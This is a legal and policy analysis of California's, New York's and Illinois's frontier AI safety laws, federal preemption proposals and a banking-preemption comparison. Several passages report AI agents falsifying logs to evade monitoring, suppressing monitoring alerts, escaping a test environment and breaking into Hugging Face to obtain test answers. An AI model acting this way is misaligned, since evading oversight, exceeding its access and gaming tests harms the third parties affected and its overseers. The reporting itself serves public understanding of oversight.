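The laws apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. None of the three laws covers a model trained with less computing, even if it is just as capable. California's legislature expected this threshold to become outdated and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 2027 and every year after that.

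The laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if one does, and how it protects the model from theft. The states leave the content mostly to the developer, so a company that makes precise promises runs a greater risk of penalties than one that makes vague ones. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

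Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The table lists the main differences between the laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
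| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, and employees can sue | None | Yes, but the act creates no right to sue |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
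| Registration | No | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Illinois copied the protection but left out these rules for lawsuits, and its list of violations that carry penalties does not include retaliation. An Illinois employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

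Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents, but all three laws penalize only large developers for failing to do so. A company with $300 million in revenue could miss the reporting deadline under all three laws without owing a penalty under any of them.

### One incident in three states

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer notice gaps in the activity logs of a model they use internally. By 5 p.m. on Wednesday, they have learned that the model falsified the logs to evade their monitoring. It did this during ordinary work, outside any test designed to provoke such behavior, and it had gained access to systems that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Under all three laws, this is a critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt.

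Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the report must reach the emergency agency and the attorney general by 5 p.m. on Saturday, March 6. New York's deadline is less clear because the law allows 72 hours from that same moment "or" from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. If the company's lawyers make a formal determination at 5 p.m. on Friday, they could argue that New York's report is not due until Monday. California allows 15 days from discovery, which gives the company until March 18.

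If the engineers discover on Wednesday that the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of the three laws requires the company to withdraw the model or tell the public. But the company's framework might commit it to restricting a model that evades monitoring. If the company ignored that commitment, the attorneys general of California and New York could seek penalties, as could Illinois's from 2028. For a first violation, a company that reported the incident to none of the three states would owe at most $1 million in each. The maximum total of $3 million is no more than 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

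### Whether one compliance program would be enough

No state forbids anything that another requires, so a company could comply with most of the three laws at once by following the strictest rule on each point. It could publish one framework detailed enough for New York and send the same incident report to all four state offices within 72 hours. It could also give every employee California's whistleblower protections and hire an auditor who meets Illinois's standard.

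The company would still have separate paperwork. It must register in New York and Illinois, list its major owners and pay a share of each state's administrative costs. Illinois requires the published risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. A developer that does not want to report on internal use every three months can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but New York and Illinois must agree to the schedule.

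The three laws would diverge more if the federal government created its own incident reporting system. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard in place of their own reporting rules, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits, so a developer might be able to use the federal system in California but not in Illinois.

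Lawyers differ on how uniform the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "common state-level regulatory model". The second description fits these three statutes better because their definitions and main duties are nearly identical. But New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, so the states' requirements could diverge without any new statute.

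### How the later laws borrowed from the earlier ones

The three laws are similar because legislators copied from one another. California's legislature passed its law, SB 53, in 2025 by 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

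New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amended act adopted much of California's text, but it set a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and added a registration requirement and the power to write regulations. It also dropped a requirement that a model's training computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

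Illinois then drew on both states' laws. Its whistleblower section follows California's wording, while its registration section and penalties follow New York's. Illinois also added a new audit requirement. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and how good its internal controls are, but the act does not require anyone to certify that the developer's framework would prevent a catastrophe. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

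New York may soon borrow from other states' laws in turn. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November on a proposal that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power AI companies use. An Illinois auditor without a New York license might not qualify, which would make it harder for a company to use a single compliance program in both states.

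### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but little of its record is public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, partly because they could reveal security weaknesses. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start issuing annual reports until January 2027, and those reports will contain only anonymized totals.

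The most prominent incident so far seems to have fallen outside the law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 AI agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets while trying to get the answers to the test.

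Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This is partly because the statute counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack only if it does catastrophic harm. Deception by a model to subvert its developer's monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, as in the March 2027 example, but a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving its developer. New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their laws would probably not cover a similar attack either.

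Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, called narrowing the law a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

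Press accounts of the suit describe claims under two broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place. These laws let the state seek more than a penalty, and Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

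Under the Unfair Competition Law, he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could also count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total much larger.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer than the Hugging Face attack to what SB 53 requires developers to report. But reports filed under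 SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot check whether a developer filed one.

Private groups cannot collect penalties under any of the three acts, but four advocacy groups have sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and seeks court orders rather than damages. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in either case are true.

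New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Laws on the use of AI

These three laws are a small part of what states have done about AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts SB 53 among more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and bills on AI focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. They regulate uses of AI such as screening job applicants, running chatbots for children, or making deepfakes (fabricated images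 or recordings of real people).

A store that buys software to rank job applicants has no duties under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model, but a state law on hiring discrimination may still apply to it. A large developer that keeps a new frontier model entirely in-house must still send California summaries of any assessments it makes of the model's catastrophic risks. A company that trains frontier models and also offers a chatbot to the public may have to follow both frontier safety laws and laws on particular uses of AI.

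A state law on hiring software protects people in that state from decisions made about them there, while a safety law such as SB 53 is meant to prevent failures at a developer that could harm people in every state. Some federal proposals would displace both kinds of law, so a bill aimed at SB 53 could also remove a state's hiring rules.

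## Federal proposals to displace state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. The ban would have covered rules on hiring software and safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Congress never enacted it, and the main later proposals would displace fewer state laws and give developers federal duties in exchange. The newest proposals move toward a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed.

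Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly audit from January 1, 2028. California and New York have no similar requirement, so the audit is a convenient test of each proposal.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House put the moratorium into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as software that ranks people for jobs or loans. Lawyers disagreed about its reach, but Bullock (2025) concluded in *AI Federalism* that it covered virtually any rule aimed at AI. It would not have replaced the state laws with federal duties. A developer facing a state lawsuit could have cited the moratorium in court.

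To make the proposed moratorium on state AI laws more acceptable, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, cut it to five years, and limited it to states that accepted new money from a federal broadband program. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

If Congress had enacted the House version that July, Illinois could still have passed SB 315, but it could not have enforced the audit requirement until July 2035, seven and a half years after the requirement was due to begin. No federal law would have required an audit in the meantime. Under the later version, Illinois could have kept its audits by refusing the broadband money. If it had taken the money, it would have had to wait until 2030 to require them.

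Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, accepts that Congress may sometimes displace state laws without replacing them, as it did with airline fares in 1978. But the moratorium was much broader than the airline statute, which left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots. Bullock compares the moratorium to a ban on state regulation of electricity in the industry's first years, which would have left the federal government to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

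The comparison is persuasive against a ban on nearly all state AI laws. It is less persuasive against displacing laws like SB 53, because training a frontier model is not a local activity the way wiring a house is. Bullock thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. He proposes that Congress decide what it wants to regulate and then preempt only state laws on the same subjects.

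Congressional Republicans tried again on November 20, 2025, to preempt state AI laws by adding a clause to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. They had not published their text when Bullock's essay appeared four days later. The defense act that President Trump signed in December did not include such a clause.

An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and by Bullock's count Republicans needed seven Democrats to reach that number. He therefore expected any serious attempt at preemption would have to come with federal rules that Democrats wanted.

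### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot preempt those laws by itself. A president's instructions to his officials override state law only when he uses a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him, and no statute lets him cancel state AI laws.

The order therefore told federal agencies to look for other ways to weaken state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose part of their broadband funding. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

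Each method has a legal weakness. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The administration can withhold broadband money only if the statute that created the program allows it. An FCC rule could preempt state law only if Congress gave the commission authority over the subject, which it has never clearly done for AI developers.

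The order has no direct effect on Illinois's audits. If the task force sued, it would have trouble arguing that federal law already displaces the audit requirement, because no federal statute regulates such audits. It could also argue that the requirement unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. California's ban applied equally to in-state and out-of-state producers, as Illinois's requirement does to developers.

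A free-speech challenge might have a better chance, since Illinois requires developers to publish their audit results. But a court might strike down only the publication requirement and leave the audit requirement in place.

The order also directed White House officials to recommend a national AI law to Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers, or how state governments buy and use AI. It made no such exception for state laws on frontier safety. The exceptions apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force.

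The order did not stop New York and Illinois from enacting their frontier safety laws afterward.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank, describes it in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* as one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to combine frontier safety rules with preemption.

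The draft House bill would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws specifically "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI products.

The line between development and use is hard to apply. A state law that requires a chatbot company to tell customers they are talking to a machine regulates how the company offers its product. If the law also requires the company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, it regulates development too. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft's most certain effect to be on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the draft could preempt all three.

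Trahan's office said that those three laws would be "federalized". It used the word "preempted" for a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and for part of another California law on labeling AI-generated content. Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction. The draft does, however, contain a federal version of most of the frontier safety duties, whereas the training-data law would stop applying without a federal replacement.

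The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, much as the states do. These developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within a year of enactment. Every six months, the auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the act and whether its safeguards were adequate. Illinois requires only one audit a year, and its auditor does not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

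The draft would replace Illinois's requirement with a stricter federal audit requirement, but both the audit section and preemption would expire three years after enactment. If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, the first federal audits would have been due by January 1, 2028, the day Illinois's requirement begins. The federal requirement would have ended on January 1, 2030, and Illinois could probably have started enforcing its own then, because preemption suspends a state statute without repealing it.

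The federal attorney general could sue for a court order requiring compliance and for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. State attorneys general could do the same if they opted in. They would also receive developers' incident reports and auditors' findings. All fifty could take part, whereas today only the attorneys general of the three states with frontier safety laws can enforce such duties. But Congress would write the rules they enforced and could change them.

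The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". He is correct about laws on model development, but the draft leaves states most of their authority over how models are used.

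### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety provisions as a separate and substantially revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors promised a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

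| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years |
| Audits | A licensed auditor checks compliance and safeguards every six months | An independent auditor checks compliance every year; for "very large" developers, a licensed organization also assesses safeguards at least every six months |
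| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports |
| How long preemption lasts | Three years | No end date |

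The FRONTIER Act defines a "very large" developer as one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the more demanding assessment applies to fewer companies than it did in the June draft. An assessor must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for weighing, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, so these decisions would depend largely on the Commerce Department's rules and the assessors it licenses.

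The bill is stronger than the state laws on incident reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so it could cover events like the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside SB 53. The bill would also penalize smaller frontier developers for failing to report, which none of the three states does.

Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But developers would report such incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, which could pass the reports to state attorneys general. The public would get only anonymized totals once a year.

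#### What the preemption clause covers

The FRONTIER Act displaces fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it displaces them permanently. California's requirement to summarize training data would probably survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because they are not on the bill's list of displaced subjects. The bill expressly preserves general laws, such as the consumer-protection statute under which California is suing OpenAI. It also preserves laws protecting minors from AI.

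A state might even keep the power to impose some direct safety rules. Suppose New York capped the computing power developers could use to train a model. The cap is not plainly a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the clause does not clearly displace it. A developer could still argue that the cap obstructs the federal scheme. It would be odd if states could restrict training but could not ask a company to describe its precautions, and Congress would probably want to settle the point before passing the bill.

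The clause covers reports to a state about safety incidents involving "an AI model", while the federal reporting requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a state required developers of medical AI to report dangerous failures, a developer could argue that the act displaces the state's rule even though the act imposes no reporting duty on that developer. But the heading refers to "frontier AI", so a court might read the clause more narrowly.

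The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover them.

The word "new" in "new substantive obligations" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law, in which case California's existing duties might survive. It could also mean obligations beyond what federal law requires, in which case a state could enforce its own matching duties. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promise of a single standard and with a clause that forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them. A court would probably find the main duties in the three state laws preempted, but the drafting could lead to years of litigation.

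#### The first year after enactment

Preemption would begin as soon as the FRONTIER Act became law, because the bill sets no later date, but the federal duties would start later. If the act became law on July 1, 2027, and courts read it as covering existing state laws, California could no longer require safety frameworks or incident reports from that day on. The Commerce Department would have until December 28, 2027, to open a channel for federal incident reports, and large developers would have until July 1, 2028, to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

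Developers might have to report few incidents to any government for up to six months, although they would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

#### Illinois's audit under the bill

The FRONTIER Act lists third-party auditing among the subjects it preempts, so Illinois's audit requirement would probably never take effect if Congress passed the bill before 2028. But the bill's own audit requirement closely resembles Illinois's, including the rules on the auditor's independence and the 30-day deadline for publishing the results.

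The two laws cover somewhat different companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois's law but not under the federal one. The reverse would be true of a developer with $40 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending. Several young AI companies spend far more than they earn, so the federal test is probably better at identifying developers whose models could be dangerous. But the first developer would not have to undergo any audit, because Illinois could no longer require one.

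The federal penalties could be much higher. A company that was 60 days late in hiring its auditor could owe up to $60 million, because each day counts as a separate violation. Illinois could seek $1 million for a first violation, or more if a court also counted each day separately. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that similar penalties in the June draft might be less stringent than the states', since New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. That may be true of a single missed report, but not of a violation that lasts for weeks.

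#### Who would enforce it

As under the June draft, both the federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue a developer for penalties and a court order, but the federal government would have priority. If Illinois wanted to sue a developer for failing to hire an auditor, it would normally have to notify the Justice and Commerce Departments first, and the Justice Department could join the case. If the Justice Department filed its own suit over the same violation, Illinois's case would have to wait. If the federal suit ended in a binding judgment for a small penalty, Illinois could not resume its case to ask for more.

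States would have no role in the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Only the federal attorney general could enforce these orders. Violating one could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

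The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. This section also restrains the federal government, because it bars any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

A provision outside the bill's preemption clause also displaces state law. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the licensed organization that assessed the model, under state or federal law, unless its willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. This protection might encourage firms to enter a risky new business, but it also removes a reason for assessors to be careful, leaving the Commerce Department's power to revoke licenses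 as the main check on poor work. It covers licensed assessors of very large developers, but not the yearly compliance auditors.

### The Senate negotiations

Senators are negotiating a bill with a more general duty for developers. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, described the terms in September. The bill would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

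Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating but had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, but said in September that the committee might hold one.

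By mid-September the negotiators had published no text. The reported terms therefore do not settle whether Illinois would lose its audit requirement, whether its attorney general could enforce the federal duty, or which agency would decide to block a model. If government experts tested every advanced model before release, they might learn more about its dangers than Illinois's auditors, who check a company's controls and paperwork. But without such testing, a duty of care might be hard to enforce until something had gone wrong.

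### Proposals for a federal floor

Trahan's revisions of November 2026 and the outline of the SAFE AI Act belong to a third type of proposal, the federal floor. One clause can determine whether a bill sets a floor or a ceiling. Congress could make the FRONTIER Act a floor by keeping every duty in it and replacing the clause that stops states from legislating with one that preserves any state law that protects the public more.

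Illinois's audit requirement would then remain in force whether or not Congress required audits too. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a developer covered by both laws could probably hire one auditor to satisfy both, since the requirements are so similar. Companies that met only Illinois's definition of a large developer would have to follow Illinois's rule.

The Illinois attorney general could still enforce SB 315 under state law without waiting for a federal suit. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal minimum, but only if Congress gave them that power, as both House texts do.

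A federal floor would give developers less uniformity than the FRONTIER Act promises. New York could still require state-licensed auditors, and Illinois could require more frequent audits. But a developer that met the strictest state's rules would usually satisfy the others. This is already largely true of the three state laws.

### Status before the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking record, still listed it as pending there in September. Like every other bill, it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. The Senate negotiators would also have to bring their bill to the new Congress.

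The June draft was a discussion draft, and its sponsors carried its main safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, so it has no separate path to passage. The executive order will remain in effect from one Congress to the next until Trump or a later president revokes it, and the task force can keep challenging state laws in court while a new Congress starts over on legislation.

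## The case for one national rule

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform AI standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Bankers and their federal regulator have made the same argument for decades. They say that following many different laws is expensive, especially for small firms, and that one large state can end up setting rules for the whole country. Advocates of AI preemption add that state laws could make the United States lose its lead over China.

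### The argument for banks

In *The Need to Preserve Uniform National Standards for National Banks*, Dugan (2009) made the fullest case for one national rule. He was Comptroller of the Currency at the time, and Congress was considering what became the Dodd-Frank Act. He began with the 1780s, when states with ports charged producers in landlocked states to move their goods to market. The Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly to end such barriers, and Dugan thought state rules for national banks would bring them back.

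His best example was a checking account. Suppose Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia each set their own rules on minimum balances and disclosures. A woman who lives in Maryland opens an account near her office in Washington, at a bank based in Virginia. All three governments could claim that their law applies, and the answer might change if she moved. The bank would also struggle to write one radio advertisement for the region. The OCC had made a similar point in 2004, noting that 40 million Americans move each year and often expect their banking arrangements to move with them.

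Dugan predicted that many banks would follow the strictest rule in their most important state everywhere they operated. One legislature's decision would then "effectively replace a national regulatory standard". He had raised a similar objection in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached a settlement on home appraisals with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders nationwide, so lenders everywhere would have had to follow New York's terms. Dugan doubted that "a one-off agreement with a single state" was a proper way to make national policy, National Mortgage News reported.

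Bankers now object to state AI laws too. In September 2025 the American Bankers Association gave the Justice Department and the National Economic Council a list of state laws it wanted federal agencies to block. Byrne, in *ABA Flags State Banking Laws that Threaten Federal Preemption*, reports that the list included Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, along with state rules on privacy, debt collection and medical debt.

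### The argument for AI

President Trump made the compliance argument in his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, December 2025). He wrote that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is hardest on start-ups. He also complained that some states regulate beyond their own borders.

Developers agree. In August 2025, while California was working on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state regulations had held back California's transistor makers. In OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked him to let developers satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks.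 California could have granted that request without preemption.

The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* warned that California "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". A House subcommittee held a hearing on the same concern, titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" One witness argued that the Constitution does not let one state "intentionally and substantially interfere with another", according to Digital Liberty's *Choosing America Over California in AI*. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told the subcommittee that the country needed a national framework to win "the computational revolution".

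Representative Erin Houchin made the international argument when she endorsed the June 2026 draft bill. She said America should not regulate itself into "falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

The argument about competition with China depends mostly on how strict the rules are, and only partly on how many there are. A demanding federal law could slow American developers as much as a demanding California law. If the rules are light, some duplicate paperwork is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI. Someone worried about China therefore has a reason to want light regulation, but still needs to show that Congress would provide it.

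### What state rules cost banks

The cost figures that banks gave the OCC in 2004 have a similar problem. The largest, $44 million for six banks, came from a single California law on credit card notices, and the banks would have had to do much the same work if Congress had required the same notice. The 250 days of programming that one bank needed for several states' lending laws are better evidence of the burden of differing state laws, but that figure doesn't separate the work required by the rules themselves from the work caused by their differences.

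Small firms have a stronger complaint. If adapting to a state's law costs $200,000 whatever the bank's size, a bank that makes 50,000 loans there pays $4 per loan, while a bank that makes 1,000 pays $200. A small bank that lends in five states pays this cost five times.

In *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, OCC economist Whalen (2004) tested whether preemption had relieved that burden. Nobody had detailed data on banks' compliance costs, so he looked at share prices. If investors thought preemption would make national banks more profitable, the banks' shares should have risen when the OCC revealed its plans. He chose four such days, from February 2003, when the agency announced that it was considering National City's petition, to January 2004, when it issued its final rules. For each company he estimated the "excess return", or how much more the shares rose than expected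 from their usual relationship with the stock market.

The sample covered 43 companies that owned only national banks and 75 that owned only state banks. The table shows the sum of the average excess returns over the four days.

| Companies | Owning national banks | Owning state banks |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.62% | +0.59% |
| Assets of $10 billion or more | +0.61% | −1.52% |
| Smaller, with offices in several states | +2.30% | +1.25% |
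| Smaller, with offices in one state | +1.42% | +0.61% |

Smaller national banks with offices in several states gained the most, 2.30 percent, as the compliance argument predicts. For a company worth $500 million, that is $11.5 million. This gain is the only figure in the table that is statistically significant by Whalen's main test, and only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. The pattern held after he adjusted for other differences between companies, with these smaller banks gaining about 1.8 percentage points more than large national banks.

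The gain is harder to interpret because the shares of smaller state banks also rose, even though the OCC's decisions did not free state banks from any state law. Whalen found no significant difference between their gains and those of similar national banks. He suggests that investors may have expected states to relax their laws for everyone, or state banks to switch to national charters. Georgia's treatment of its own banks makes the first explanation plausible. But Whalen measured every company against the S&P 500, an index of large companies, so small banks' shares might have outperformed it on those four days for reasons unrelated to the decisions.

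Even if the gain was real, it may not have come from lower compliance costs. Companies with an unusually large share of home-equity loans, which Whalen used as a rough sign of subprime lending, gained about 2 percentage points more than others. Investors may have liked that these lenders could charge fees and use loan terms that states had banned. Whalen acknowledged that his study gave no evidence about the effect on consumers.

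The study therefore modestly supports the claim that differing state laws burden small firms. There is very little evidence in it that they were a serious problem for large banks, whose gain of 0.61 percent was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Whether preemption made the rules uniform

After 2004, a national bank could lend under much the same mortgage rules in every state, but the rules were not uniform for borrowers. Before federal preemption, a mortgage lender's duties depended mainly on where the house was. Afterward they also depended on the lender's charter and owner, so two neighbors with similar loans could have different protections.

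McCoy (2009), a law professor testifying to the House, blamed this fragmentation by type of lender for much of what had gone wrong, because it led regulators to compete for jurisdiction. Banks make a similar complaint about the states, but federal law had created many of the divisions she described.

Congress extended some uniformity to state banks. Dugan pointed out that since 1997 a state bank with branches in other states has had the same preemption there as a national bank. The right to export interest rates also gives uniformity to banks, but not to their customers. A cardholder with three cards may be subject to the rate laws of three states other than her own.

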